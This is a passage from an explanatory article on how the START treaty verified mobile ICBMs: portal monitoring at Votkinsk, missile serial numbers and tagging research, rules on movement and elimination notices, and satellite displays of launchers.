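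Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever used its right to monitor Promontory. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*, nobody from the former Soviet side had monitored it by December 1997. Under the treaty it remained a "facility subject to continuous monitoring", which the US State Department's *Definitions Annex* defines as one where monitoring is permitted but has not begun. The right expired on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had ended.

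Cost may explain Russia's lack of interest. It would have had to pay for a permanent team and equipment to watch a plant making stages for a missile that stayed in silos. Russia did keep its INF monitors at Magna until 31 May 2001. After that, the Americans at Votkinsk had no Russian counterparts in the United States, although the system was legally reciprocal.

### What the count could prove

If the fence and gates worked, the declarations at Votkinsk set an upper limit on how many complete missiles left the plant. Suppose the host declared 40 missiles in a year (an invented figure). No more than 40 could have left, because the monitors checked every undeclared load large enough to hold one. The number might be slightly lower if any declared canisters were empty.

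This was much better evidence than satellite estimates of production, but it was only one part of the sum needed to check the treaty's limits:

missiles now = missiles at the start + missiles built since − missiles launched or destroyed

Monitors at the Votkinsk portal could count only the missiles built at that plant since monitoring began. They could not tell how many missiles were already in storage, or whether workers were assembling others at a different plant. They could record a railcar's declared contents and the number on the canister, but they had no right to follow the railcar, so they could not tell where the missile went next.

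## The serial number on each missile

START required each side to put a unique identifier, in practice a factory serial number, on every mobile ICBM and to give the other side a list of the identifiers. American inspectors needed these because they might see a missile again after it left Votkinsk, at a base, a repair shop or a storage site, and had to know whether Moscow had already declared it.

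In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) explain the counting problem with an example. Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at another in December. The country might have 120 missiles, or it might have 50 and move them between sites. Inspecting every site on the same day would give the true total, but it would also reveal where all the missiles were.

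If every permitted missile carries a valid mark, any missile without one is evidence of a violation, and inspectors can judge it without counting or locating the others. Fetter and Garwin describe this as turning a numerical limit into a ban on unmarked missiles. The marks gave START some of the advantage of a complete ban.

Marks make a hidden missile harder to keep, though they do not help anyone find it. Its owner cannot safely send it to a declared base or repair shop, where inspectors might see it. Fetter and Garwin argue that the owner would need a separate, secret system for storing, repairing and testing such missiles, and that more people would then know about the violation.

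### What Annex 6 required

The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, Annex 6 to the inspection protocol, sets out the rules. The identifier was a production number made of letters and digits, which the owner never reused. The owner applied it "using its own technology", so Soviet workers marked Soviet missiles without Americans having to touch them.

According to the US government commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators expected the identifier to be the factory's ordinary serial number. Soviet negotiators said that the identifier might be part of a longer number and that they would mask the other characters. The Americans did not object, as long as they could read the identifier.

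The place for the number depended on the missile's age and packaging:

- If a missile in a canister already existed when the two presidents signed the treaty, its number went on the canister.
- If it left the plant after the signing, it had a number on the canister and another on the first stage inside. The owner had to declare which two numbers belonged together.
- If the missile had no canister, like the American Peacekeeper, the number went on the first stage.

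The owner could not change any of these numbers later. The exception for older missiles came from Soviet negotiators, who said they did not know the first-stage numbers with great certainty and considered it an unacceptable burden to open every canister and check. As a result, the weaker marking applied to the entire mobile force that existed in July 1991.

Inspectors could read the serial numbers when they checked the opening declarations, visited a new facility, carried out a data-update inspection, checked a base after an exercise dispersal or watched an elimination. The monitors at the factory gate could read them too. Annex 6 did not give inspectors this right during suspect-site inspections or inspections that counted warheads.

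Inspectors could not read the serial number in a few cases. They could not read it on a mobile-type missile kept in a silo, because the missile would have had to be lifted out. If circumstances beyond the host's control kept a launcher from returning to base, the host could give the launcher's coordinates instead of letting inspectors read the number. After an exercise dispersal, the host could do this for any launcher still away, whatever the reason. The United States could then look for the launcher by satellite, but could not have read a serial number that way.

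The host's escort chose where inspectors stood to read a serial number, but they had to be able to read it accurately from there. If part of the launcher covered the number, the host had to put a copy on a visible part of the canister or stage. The rule was sensible, but it gave the host a legitimate reason to duplicate serial numbers.

The first-stage number was usually hidden inside the canister. Inspectors could read it only if it was visible without opening the canister, or when workers removed the missile for elimination.

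### Following one missile

The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* gave each side 30 days after the treaty took effect to list the serial number of every existing mobile ICBM and the facility that held it. For a missile in transit, the list gave its destination. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* classes the serial numbers as non-releasable information, so the governments did not publish them and outside researchers could not check the list.

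Suppose that in 1996 Votkinsk built an SS-25 with the number K417 on its canister and M902 on its first stage (both invented). Its record would have grown like this:

1. Before the missile left the plant, the Russian escort told the American monitors its numbers. At the portal they could read K417 on the canister.
2. Within five days of production, Russia reported the new missile to the United States, with its location and its pair of numbers.
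3. When the missile reached a storage site, Russia had 48 hours to report the journey. The notice gave both facilities, the dates, the means of transport and the identifier.
4. Inspectors who later visited the missile's base read K417 and checked that the list placed it there.
5. At the end of the missile's life, workers removed it from its canister. Inspectors could then read M902 and confirm that it belonged with K417.

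At a declared site, the inspectors' readings might fail to match the record in several ways:

| What inspectors find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A number that is not on the list | An undeclared missile, or an error in the list |
| A number listed at another site, with no notice of a move by the deadline | Two missiles with one number, or a late notice |
| The same number on two canisters | An undeclared missile with a copied number |
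| A first-stage number that does not belong with the canister number | Somebody has exchanged the missile inside |
| A listed number on a copy, while the original is hidden | Nothing, because the number matches the record |

An undeclared missile at a secret site would produce no mismatch at all, since no inspector would be there to read it.

Some mismatches would also have innocent causes. Russia could report a journey up to 48 hours after it ended, so inspectors might find a missile at a base before the United States had received notice of its arrival. The inspectors would have had to wait for that notice before drawing any conclusion.

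Fetter and Garwin doubted that inspectors would ever find an unmarked missile in this way. The host country controls access to its sites, and a cheating government would rather delay or refuse an inspection than let inspectors find the evidence. A refusal would look suspicious, but Fetter and Garwin worried that other countries might come to accept only an unmarked missile as proof, which would make it harder to act on a refusal.

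### Data-update inspections

Inspectors' regular opportunity to read serial numbers away from the factory was the data-update inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these inspections were meant to help confirm the numbers and types of weapons that the latest notifications gave for a site. Under the US State Department's *Inspection Protocol*, as later amended, they could begin in late June 1995, 205 days after the treaty took effect.

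Each side could carry out 15 data-update inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility and only one under way at a time. Suspect-site inspections counted toward the same limit, so a side that made three had 12 data-update inspections left. The 15 also had to cover silo bases, submarine bases, bomber airfields, test ranges, and storage and repair sites.

At a base for road-mobile missiles, the inspection began when the team named the base. Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and any container large enough to hold a missile from leaving. Within 24 hours of the team naming the base, the host had to bring the team there and recall launchers that were out on the road. Launchers were exempt from recall if they were moving to a new base or could not return for reasons beyond the host's control.

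The team leader then picked one of the base's restricted areas, small sites that each housed up to ten launchers. The inspectors could examine that area and the base's maintenance facility. Launchers there could leave only with the inspectors' consent, while normal movements could resume at the other restricted areas six hours after the opening briefing and paperwork. An inspection lasted up to 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed to extend it.

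The host did not know in advance which restricted area the inspectors would choose, so it had to keep every area in order. But even if the United States had used its whole inspection allowance on road-mobile bases, its inspectors could have read the serial numbers of no more than about 150 deployed missiles a year, plus any at the maintenance facilities. And after two data-update inspections at a base, its commander knew there could be no more that year.

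### Using the same number twice

The system's main weakness was that the owner made the marks. A factory that could paint K417 on one canister could paint it on another, and an inspector looking at either would see a valid number.

The owner would then have to keep inspectors from ever seeing both missiles together, and keep the missiles' locations consistent with each other and with its own notices. If inspectors read K417 at a base on Monday and at a repair plant 2,000 kilometres away on Tuesday, Russia would have to explain how the missile had got there. The limit of one data-update inspection at a time made this kind of discovery less likely. However, a team that had finished at one site could go straight to another served by the same point of entry, so the second reading might come only a day or two after the first.

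The owner also could not park the copy next to the original. The base would then have one more missile than Russia had declared there, and the inspectors would notice the wrong total before they compared any serial numbers. Only one of the two missiles could fill the declared place at a time, and the other would have to stay hidden.

A cheating government could still have benefited from having the two missiles take turns. The hidden missile could have gone to a declared repair shop under the other's number, and crews could have trained with it openly. This would have removed some of the need for the secret parallel system that Fetter and Garwin expected. But staff would have had to coordinate the swaps with every inspection and movement notice, and mechanics might have noticed that K417 was a different missile from the one they had seen the day before.

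For new missiles from Votkinsk, the count at the portal made this kind of fraud much harder. The monitors learned each missile's number before it left, so they would have noticed if the plant had used K417 twice. Russia could instead have sent out the second missile as K418 and repainted it as K417 later, but the monitors would already have counted it, and Russia would still have had to account for K418 on the list. An uncounted copy would have had to come from a secret assembly plant or an old stockpile.

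Old stockpiles were therefore the larger problem. For the SS-25s and SS-24s that had left their plants before American monitors arrived, the only source for the serial numbers was the owner's declaration. The oldest of these missiles also had no declared first-stage number, so inspectors watching an elimination could not have told whether someone had switched the missile in the canister.

Eliminating a missile could still have limited what the owner could do with a copy. Once inspectors had confirmed the elimination of K417, its number would have come off the list of existing missiles, and the owner could no longer have presented the surviving copy under that number at a declared site.

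### Tags that the owner could not copy

American laboratories had tried to make a mark that even the missile's owner could not duplicate. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006) describes the effort, part of which Fuller managed for the Department of Energy from 1990 to 1992. The US government spent $30 million on the work over six years. The designers assumed that a cheating country would have an unlimited budget and great technical skill, and that no inspectors would be present when it worked on the tag.

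The best-known design was the reflective-particle tag from Sandia National Laboratories. A technician put a patch of clear plastic containing flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, directly on the missile. The flakes settled at random positions and angles. According to *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a contractor's report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, inspectors would have read the tag with a device that lit it from 20 directions and photographed the reflections each time. At a later inspection, a computer would have compared new photographs with the originals and calculated how closely they matched. To copy the tag, a counterfeiter would have had to place a large number of tiny flakes at exactly the right angles.

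In about 1988 or 1989 another laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, secretly defeated the first version for the US military's Joint Staff. Fuller thinks the embarrassment was one reason money for further work became plentiful. From then on, one laboratory would develop a tag and another would try to defeat it.

Sandia's improved version cured under an ultraviolet lamp, gave brighter reflections and was harder to tamper with. It went through a field trial in April 1992. A later reader could handle several kinds of particle tag. Its designers set the matching threshold so that the chances of rejecting a genuine tag and of accepting a different one were each below one in a million. At that rate, inspectors who read 1,000 genuine tags would have had less than a 0.1 percent chance of even one false alarm.

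Pacific Northwest Laboratories worked on a method that needed no added material. Many missile casings are made of fibres set in resin, with tiny irregularities that differ from place to place. A scanner sent ultrasound into a chosen patch and recorded the pattern of echoes. The patch was part of the missile, so nobody could move it to another one. Fetter and Garwin had noted that a government could even publish such a pattern, because the method was secure as long as nobody could reproduce the structure.

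In tests, the ultrasonic patterns were unique, and the system was very unlikely to mistake one patch for another. But it too often rejected the correct patch, because a small error in positioning the scanner changed the reading. The testers also did not know whether the pattern would stay the same over the years or in different weather. Under a treaty, each false rejection would have looked like evidence of cheating, and after enough of them, inspectors might have dismissed real evidence.

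The accounts disagree about how far the ultrasonic method got. Fuller writes that an interagency group accepted it along with the improved particle tag, and that the Pentagon made both ready for use. Hill and colleagues write that the ultrasonic method's developers recommended shelving it after the tests, and that the Defense Nuclear Agency took it no further. Their report is probably more reliable on this point, since they worked on the tests and wrote soon afterwards.

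A cheaper method, also from Pacific Northwest, was to photograph a printed label through a microscope and use the fine details of its surface as a fingerprint. This could have made an ordinary serial number much harder to copy. But inspectors had to compare the pictures by eye, and Hill and colleagues thought the differences could be too subtle for that.

### Why START settled for production numbers

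Fuller did not know why the negotiators gave up the advanced tags. He thought it plausible that one or both governments found them too complicated or intrusive, or that the US government simply wanted to finish the treaty.

Timing probably mattered. The United States demonstrated the particle tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, but according to Hill and colleagues none of the laboratories' tags was then ready for production. Fuller dates the final American approval to 1991 or 1992, and the presidents signed START in July 1991. The negotiators would have had to write detailed rules for equipment that was still changing, and the CargoScan dispute had just shown how much trouble that could cause.

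Secrecy was another difficulty. The tags were supposed to have no hidden features, so that the Soviet side could check that they were harmless, yet the US government classified much of the work, especially the methods that had defeated earlier designs. Soviet experts would have had good reason to be wary of foreign material glued to a missile, and American officials would have faced the same problem with Soviet tags on the Peacekeeper. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) gives similar concerns about safety and intrusiveness as a reason countries might refuse standard tags on warheads.

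Fetter and Garwin pointed out that a tag on an unsealed canister identifies only the canister, because the owner can exchange the missile inside. One suggested remedy was to wrap the whole canister in a mesh of optical fibre that would record any cut. Sealing canisters would probably have required foreign inspectors on site and made maintenance harder.

For START's purposes, a tag on the canister might have been enough. The treaty counted every canister as one missile, so a tag that nobody could copy would have stopped an undeclared canister from passing as a declared one. It would not have revealed a canister that inspectors never got near. The United States therefore lost the most from giving up the tags in cases where an old, uncounted missile might have used declared facilities under a copied number.

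Sandia continued to develop the particle tag after START. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, by Smartt, Sinclair and Sweatt, describes the later system as robust, cheap and hard to counterfeit. But New START, the successor treaty signed in 2010, still identified missiles by the owner's own serial numbers. Its inspection annex, published by NTI, required a number on every ICBM.

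## Rules on location, movement and elimination

A missile's serial number helped inspectors only if they had an up-to-date record of where that missile was supposed to be. Missiles moved between factories, depots and bases, so each government had to tell the other about changes. START also restricted where missiles could be and how they could travel, which made it a violation for a missile to be in the wrong place.

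### The data base and the notices

The treaty's database, the Memorandum of Understanding, listed each side's weapons by type and facility as of 1 September 1990. Under the notification protocol, each side had 30 days after the treaty took effect to update every figure. Full updates followed every six months. Between updates, each side had five days to report any change that no other notice covered.

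The protocol had no separate notice for an ordinary new missile leaving its plant, although New START later added one. Russia still had to report the departure within five days because it changed the figures. Officials in Washington could compare these reports with the count from the monitors at Votkinsk.

A government had to give earlier notice of some events: 48 hours before the first prototype of a new missile left its plant, and 90 days before the first missile left a new plant. The 90 days gave the other side time to prepare to monitor the new plant. By 1 February each year, each side also sent a non-binding forecast of its deployed forces at the end of that year.

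The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had set up in their capitals under a 1987 agreement. The centre that received a notice had one hour to acknowledge it. The two sides gave times in Greenwich Mean Time and numbered each notice so that a correction could refer to the original.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, part of the US government commentary, the notices were meant to help each side interpret its satellite images and prepare its inspections. For example, if a satellite photographed a launcher hundreds of kilometres from its base, American analysts could check whether Russia had reported a move, and the United States could ask about that launcher if it had not.

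### Where a missile could be

A deployed road-mobile launcher had to be based in a restricted area of no more than five square kilometres. Each area could hold up to ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. The shelters in an area could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. American analysts could check this limit by satellite even when the launchers were away.

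The restricted areas of a base lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, which is slightly smaller than England and equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 200 kilometres. Each deployment area could contain only one base for road-mobile missiles, which avoided arguments about which base a launcher belonged to. The United States therefore knew exactly where a launcher was based, but only roughly where it might be when it was away from its base.

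Each side had to base its rail-mobile launchers in rail garrisons. It could have up to seven garrisons, each with no more than five parking sites for trains. Trains carrying the same type of missile normally had to have the same number of launchers and support cars, which made them easier to recognise from above.

The US Department of State treaty text allowed non-deployed missiles to be kept at only ten kinds of site, some of which mattered only for submarine missiles. A spare SS-25 would normally have been at a base's maintenance facility, a production plant, a repair or storage site, an elimination site or a test range, or in transit to one of them.

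The treaty also limited how many missiles some of these sites could hold and how close they could be to the launchers:

- A base's maintenance facility could hold two non-deployed missiles of each type based there, and had to store them apart from any spare launchers.
- Each side could have no more than 50 storage and repair sites for long-range missiles.
- Production, repair and storage sites for a type of road-mobile missile had to be at least 100 kilometres from any deployment area for that type. The negotiators exempted two existing Soviet storage sites.
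- Each side could have no more than 30 transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry a road-mobile missile and load it onto a launcher.

Most of these rules supported the ban on rapid reloading, which for a mobile launcher meant installing another missile in less than four hours. A crew might have managed that with a spare missile nearby, but would have found it much harder if the spares were 100 kilometres away.

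The treaty also restricted first-stage motors, which were small enough to leave Votkinsk by a side gate unchecked. It allowed them only at the missile plants and at declared sites that made, stored or tested them, so taking one to a secret workshop was illegal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, even one motor found outside those places would have been a violation.

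### Permitted movements

The rules for a journey depended on whether the missile was deployed and why it was moving.

| Movement | Notice | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Routine movement by road: a trip for training, maintenance or testing that ends where it began | None | Must stay in the deployment area |
| Routine movement by rail | 24 hours before leaving, and within 24 hours of returning | Half of the deployed rail launchers at once |
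| Relocation: a one-way move of a deployed launcher and its missile | 24 hours before leaving, and within 48 hours of arriving | 25 days; 15 percent of deployed road launchers at once, or five if that is more (20 percent or five for rail) |
| Transit: a one-way move of a non-deployed missile or launcher | Within 48 hours of arriving | 30 days |
| Exercise dispersal | Within 18 hours of starting and 8 hours of finishing | 30 days; two in any two calendar years; road launchers must stay in the deployment area |
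| Operational dispersal | Within 18 hours of starting, with reasons; another notice at the end | None |

During routine movements, every road-mobile launcher at a base could be out on the same day, and Russia did not have to tell anyone. The negotiators thought the boundary of the deployment area limited them enough. Trains had no such boundary during routine movements, so half of them had to stay in their garrisons.

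The cap on relocations applied to the whole country. With 300 deployed road launchers, for example, Russia could have had 45 relocating at once. Without a cap, it could have claimed that most of its launchers were moving between bases, and inspectors could not have required it to recall them.

Transit left the longest gap in the record. A missile could leave a storage site without advance notice, the journey could take 30 days, and Russia then had another 48 hours to report the move. If Russia sent no other notice, the American record of that missile could have been wrong for 32 days.

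### One missile's relocation

In this hypothetical journey, Russia takes nine days to move the launcher carrying K417, the SS-25 from the earlier example, to a new base. The launcher leaves at hour 0, and Russia sends each notice as late as the rules allow.

| Hour | What happens | What the United States knows |
|---|---|---|
| −24 | Russia sends the first notice | One launcher and its missile will leave a named restricted area for a named destination on a given date |
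| 0 | The launcher leaves | Nothing new, unless a satellite sees it go |
| 30 | It leaves its deployment area | Nothing new |
| 100 and 190 | The crew records its position | Nothing new |
| 216 | It reaches the new base | Nothing new, unless a satellite sees it arrive |
| 264 | Russia sends the second notice | The missile is K417, it arrived on a given date, and it was at two reported places at hours 100 and 190 |

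The first notice did not have to include the serial number, but the United States could look up which missiles belonged to that restricted area and narrow the possibilities to ten at most. If Russia changed the plan, it had to report the change at least 12 hours before the scheduled date. A delay of more than four days required another notice with the new date.

While the launcher was outside its deployment area, Russia had to record its position at least once every four days, but did not have to report the positions until after the launcher arrived. In this example, the latest position was 74 hours old when the United States received it, too old to help anyone plan an attack on the launcher. But American analysts could compare the reported positions with satellite images they already had, so Russia would have risked getting caught if it had invented a route.

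The launcher had to arrive by hour 600, the end of the 25th day, and Russia had to report its arrival by hour 648 at the latest. If no notice had come by then, the United States would have known that something was wrong, though not where the launcher was.

### Exercise dispersals and the count afterwards

START allowed exercises in which crews practised dispersal, moving launchers out of their bases so that an attack on the bases would miss them. The rules on routine movement already let all of a base's road launchers leave at once, and an exercise did not let them leave the deployment area. The main benefit of declaring an exercise was that, until it ended, the United States could not begin a data-update or warhead inspection at a participating base, or ask for launchers there to be displayed.

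Once one side had chosen a base to inspect, the treaty required the inspection to finish before the base's launchers dispersed for an exercise. This prevented a government from avoiding the inspection by announcing an exercise just after the choice was made. An exercise also could not begin from a new base until inspectors had visited it or their time to do so had run out.

Russia had eight hours after the exercise ended to report how many launchers had not returned to each restricted area. It also had to say where each missing launcher was and why, unless it was willing to take inspectors to a road launcher. The launchers that had returned then had to stay at the base while the United States decided whether to inspect.

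According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could inspect one base if up to four road-mobile bases had taken part, and two if five, six or seven had. The general limit was 40 percent of the participating bases, with a separate allowance for rail bases. The inspectors checked that

launchers at the base + launchers still away ≤ launchers declared for the base

Suppose a base had 27 declared launchers and Russia reported that two were still away. The inspectors should have found no more than 25. If they found 26, the base had one launcher too many, even if every launcher looked normal and had a valid serial number on its missile.

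This could expose an extra launcher that had returned to the base with the others, but not one that Russia had never declared and had left in the forest. The inspectors also had to choose the right base. If seven bases had taken part and one had an extra launcher, inspectors who picked two bases at random would have had a 29 percent chance of including that one.

### Operational dispersals

An operational dispersal was meant for a real crisis. It could involve any number of mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, and last for any length of time. The government that declared one could suspend almost all its notices, refuse inspections and displays, and stop eliminating weapons, or do only some of these. The other government could suspend the same obligations without declaring a dispersal of its own.

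This exception was very large, because a government could have invoked it whenever it liked and the treaty did not say when the dispersal had to end. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators accepted this because both governments put the survival of their nuclear forces first. They allowed governments to suspend provisions that might endanger those forces or reveal militarily important information. In an agreed statement, they limited operational dispersals to crises in which a government considered one necessary to protect its forces, and they expected such dispersals to be rare.

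Their reasoning fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state can safely allow less monitoring when it fears an attack. Under a strict time limit, a government that expected an attack would probably have kept its launchers hidden anyway and broken the treaty. The exception let it keep them hidden legally and return to the normal rules later.

Throughout, neither side could suspend continuous monitoring at the missile plants, so the Americans at Votkinsk would still have counted new missiles. Each side also still had to announce missile launches, because the other might have mistaken an unannounced test for an attack.

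Using an operational dispersal to hide cheating would also have attracted attention. The government had to announce the dispersal within 18 hours and give reasons, and it risked losing its own inspection rights in return. If it stopped eliminating weapons, it could not later claim to have destroyed some while inspectors were shut out.

A country could declare a dispersal over only once its road-mobile launchers were back in their deployment areas or relocating. Notices resumed within three days and inspections after four, and the other side could request two extra displays.

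The government could catch up on its notices by sending either every notice it had missed or a complete update of the data base with notices of any unfinished movements. The negotiators wanted the other side to end up with the same information either way, but the data base did not include serial numbers. On a literal reading, a government that chose the update could have left the other side's list of serial numbers out of date, perhaps until the missiles moved again or inspectors read the numbers at a base.

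### How a missile left the count

A mobile missile normally left the count when its owner destroyed it in front of foreign inspectors. START limited spare mobile missiles, so a false report of destruction could have made room under the limit for another one. The treaty did not limit the total stock of spare silo missiles, so the owner could destroy a silo missile without inspectors present, in any way that made it unusable.

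*START I*, a legal analysis of the elimination rules, describes the procedure for a missile in a canister:

1. At least 30 days beforehand, the owner reported the missile's serial number and where and when it would destroy the missile.
2. Workers removed the warheads, possibly months earlier and at another site. The treaty did not require the owner to destroy them.
3. At the elimination site, inspectors measured the missile and canister and read the serial number. If they could not tell which type of missile it was, the owner had to help them, for example by opening a hatch or cutting a hole in the canister.
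4. Workers burned or blew up the stages, or destroyed them after liquefying and removing all the fuel. They also had to crush, flatten, cut up or blow up other parts, including the nozzles, motor cases and the platform that held the warheads.
5. Workers cut up, crushed or blew up the canister.
6. The inspectors watched the destruction and signed a report with the escort. Their governments decided later whether the owner had complied.

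The missile then stopped counting, and the owner had five days to report the change.

The owner did not always have to take a missile out of its canister before destroying it. Soviet negotiators said that solid-fuel missiles were dangerous outside their climate-controlled canisters, and insisted on principle that a missile and its canister belonged together. Destroying missiles inside their canisters weakened the check on serial numbers, because inspectors might never have seen the number on the first stage.

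Launchers needed their own procedure because they were also useful as heavy vehicles. Workers had to destroy the mechanism that raised the missile and shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 metres, but the owner could keep the vehicle for other work. The treaty banned reattaching the pieces. American negotiators had reason to want this ban, because Soviet workers had welded sections back onto some shorter-range missile launchers after eliminating them under the INF Treaty. Workers had to cut rail launchers in half.

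A missile could also leave the count through a test launch, a ground test of its motors, an accident or display in a museum. After a test launch, the owner had to destroy the empty canister in the open or at an elimination site, but inspectors had no right to watch. Under the US State Department's inspection protocol, however, they could check canisters declared empty at test ranges, elimination sites and missile bases. If an accident destroyed a missile, the owner had five days to report the probable time and place, and the circumstances if known.

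## Displays of launchers in the open

START let each side keep its launchers in shelters at their bases, so a satellite photograph of a restricted area might show only roofs. Inspectors could look inside, but each data-update inspection covered only one restricted area. To let each side count more launchers at once, Article XII required a country, on request, to bring its launchers out and leave them in view of the other side's satellites.

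These displays took little extra effort from the requesting country, because the country that owned the launchers did most of the work. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the United States and Russia would have used their satellites to watch each other even without a treaty.

### From the request to the photograph

Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, a request to display road-mobile launchers had to name a base and the restricted areas the requesting side wanted to see. Article XII of the US Department of State treaty text then required the host to open the roofs of all the shelters in those areas and move every launcher there either next to its shelter or halfway out of it, without camouflage or other concealment. Because the roofs were open, the host could not hide a launcher inside a shelter.

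The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it. A host that began at the 12-hour deadline therefore had to keep its launchers in view for six hours, while one that began after two hours had to do so for 16.

The requesting side could choose the time of day for a display. If Russia received a request at 9 p.m. local time, its launchers had to be in view from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. the next day, when a satellite that needed daylight could photograph them. But Russia would have had the whole night to prepare.

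The host could cancel a display if circumstances beyond its control made it impossible. It had to give its reasons within 12 hours of receiving the request and, if possible, say roughly when a display could take place. A cancelled display did not count against the annual quota, so the other side could ask again. Article XII had no similar provision for cloud cover over the base.

The same article covered trains and bombers:

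- **Trains:** The host had to move each whole train out of its shelter to another place in the garrison. One request could cover up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in any garrison.
- **Bombers:** The host had to display all the heavy bombers at one air base, except any that maintenance or operations kept from moving. It had 12 hours to report how many those were.

A train might be incomplete because some of its cars were at the garrison's maintenance facility. If the host could not reassemble the train within the 12 hours allowed for preparing a display, it had to give notice at least three hours before the cars left. It could not wait for a display request and then claim that a missing launcher car was under repair.

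The United States had no mobile launchers in service, so Russia could use its own requests only for American bombers.

### How many launchers a year

Each side could make seven requests a year, and each request could cover only road launchers, only trains or only bombers. A request for road launchers could cover only one base, and no more than ten percent of the other side's deployed road launchers could be based in the restricted areas it named. Neither side could ask for more than two displays a year at the same base.

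Suppose Russia had 360 deployed road launchers. One request could cover up to 36 of them. If the United States used all seven requests on road launchers, the yearly maximum would be

7 × 10% × 360 = 252 showings

The displays might include the same launcher twice, because the United States could return to a base. Even without repeats, a year of displays could cover at most 70 percent of the force.

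The real maximum could easily be lower, because each request named whole restricted areas. Four areas with nine launchers each would exactly reach the limit of 36 per request. If each area had ten launchers, a fourth area would exceed the limit, so a request could cover only 30 launchers and a year's requests only 210. Requests for trains and bombers also counted toward the quota. If the United States used four of its seven requests on those, it could see at most 108 road launchers.

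Suppose the 360 launchers were spread evenly over ten bases, and one base also kept an undeclared launcher in a restricted area. One request covering a whole base, chosen at random, would have a 10 percent chance of including the extra launcher. Three requests at different bases would have a 30 percent chance, and seven would have a 70 percent chance. These figures assume that nobody moved the launcher after a request arrived.

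Neither government appears to have published how many displays it requested. Requests went through the treaty's notification system, and Article VIII called for consultations before either government released information from that system. The United States may have made far fewer requests than the treaty allowed. It is unclear how often Russia cancelled a display.

### What the photograph could prove

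American analysts could compare the photograph with Russia's declaration. If Russia was complying,

launchers in view ≤ launchers declared for those restricted areas

If the photograph showed 37 launchers when Russia had declared 36, Russia had an undeclared launcher, had made an error in its declaration or had failed to report a move. A photograph of 29 would have proved much less, because the other seven might have been out on routine movements, which Russia did not have to report. Article XII applied only to launchers inside the named areas, and Russia did not have to recall the others.

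A display therefore could not help find a launcher hidden in a forest, or even a declared launcher that stayed away from its base. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), which criticises the successor treaty, gives an example of the second problem. It quotes a 2005 US government finding that Russia had kept deployed SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods. A display in those areas would not have included the missing launchers.

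Analysts could easily count launchers in satellite photographs, but they also could not identify individual missiles, because they could not read an ordinary serial number on a canister. If Russia had kept an undeclared launcher at a base while a declared one was in the field, the total would have looked right. Inspectors would have had a chance of noticing only if they read the number on the missile.

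A photograph also could not show whether a canister was empty, though START counted it as full either way. A more serious limitation was that displays covered only launchers and the missiles on them, so a secret stock of missiles in a warehouse would not have appeared in any photograph of a base.

For simple counting, though, a display had advantages over an inspection. In the example above, it could cover 36 launchers, compared with at most ten in the restricted area that inspectors chose. No escort chose the viewpoint, and analysts could keep the photograph and study it again.

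### Why short notice mattered

After a request arrived, a government with an undeclared launcher at a base had at most 12 hours to get it out of sight. The government needed a crew and a hiding place, and a satellite might photograph the launcher as it left.

In 12 hours, a launcher averaging 30 kilometres an hour (an assumed speed) could still travel 360 kilometres, far enough to reach most hiding places in a deployment area. Unlike the inspection rules, Article XII did not require Russia to stop launchers from leaving, so an undeclared launcher could have left among others on routine movements.

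A well-prepared government could probably have avoided being surprised by a request, but it would have had to stay prepared all year. It could have kept the extra launcher at a declared base with a crew always ready to leave when a request came, or kept it permanently elsewhere, which would have required the same kind of secret support system as an unmarked missile.

A base was under less pressure after its second display in a year, because its commander knew there would be no more that year, except possibly after an operational dispersal. Inspectors might still come, however, under the separate limit for data-update inspections.

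The treaty did not let a display and an inspection overlap at the same base. The United States could not request a display at a base it had named for inspection until the inspectors had left. It also could not name a base for inspection while a display there was pending or under way. This was probably because inspectors needed the launchers to stay where they were, while a display required crews to move them.

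Following a display with an inspection could still have been valuable. If a photograph showed six launchers in a restricted area where Russia had declared nine, the United States could have named the base for inspection once the display ended. Russia would then have had 24 hours to recall the missing three. If inspectors chose that area, they should have found all nine, apart from any that were relocating or could not return.

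### The INF displays at SS-25 bases

Displays of mobile launchers began under the INF Treaty. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, explains that displays let American satellites check whether the Soviet Union was hiding banned SS-20s at SS-25 bases that American inspectors could not visit. Inspectors could visit an SS-25 base only if the Soviet Union had previously declared it as an SS-20 base. The display rule did not apply to any American bases.

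The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *INF Treaty Text* gives the procedure, which START later changed in several ways:

| | INF Treaty | START, for road launchers |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts looked for | Banned SS-20s | More launchers than declared |
| Time to prepare | Up to 6 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| End of display | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Area covered | One whole base | Named restricted areas at one base, with up to 10 percent of the deployed force |
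| Position of launchers | Completely outside their shelters | Beside their shelters or halfway out |
| Requests | Six per calendar year | Seven a year, shared with trains and bombers |
| Displays at the same base | No annual limit, apart from the six requests | Two a year |

The longer preparation time made START's displays easier to evade. Under the INF rules, the United States could send a request at 6 a.m. local time and photograph the launchers between noon and 6 p.m. For much of the year, both the preparation and the display would have been in daylight, when a satellite might also have seen a launcher leaving. Under START, fitting both into daylight would have required 18 hours of it, more than Moscow gets even in midsummer.

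START may have allowed more time partly because one deadline had to work for trains and bombers as well as road launchers. The treaty gives no reason for the change.

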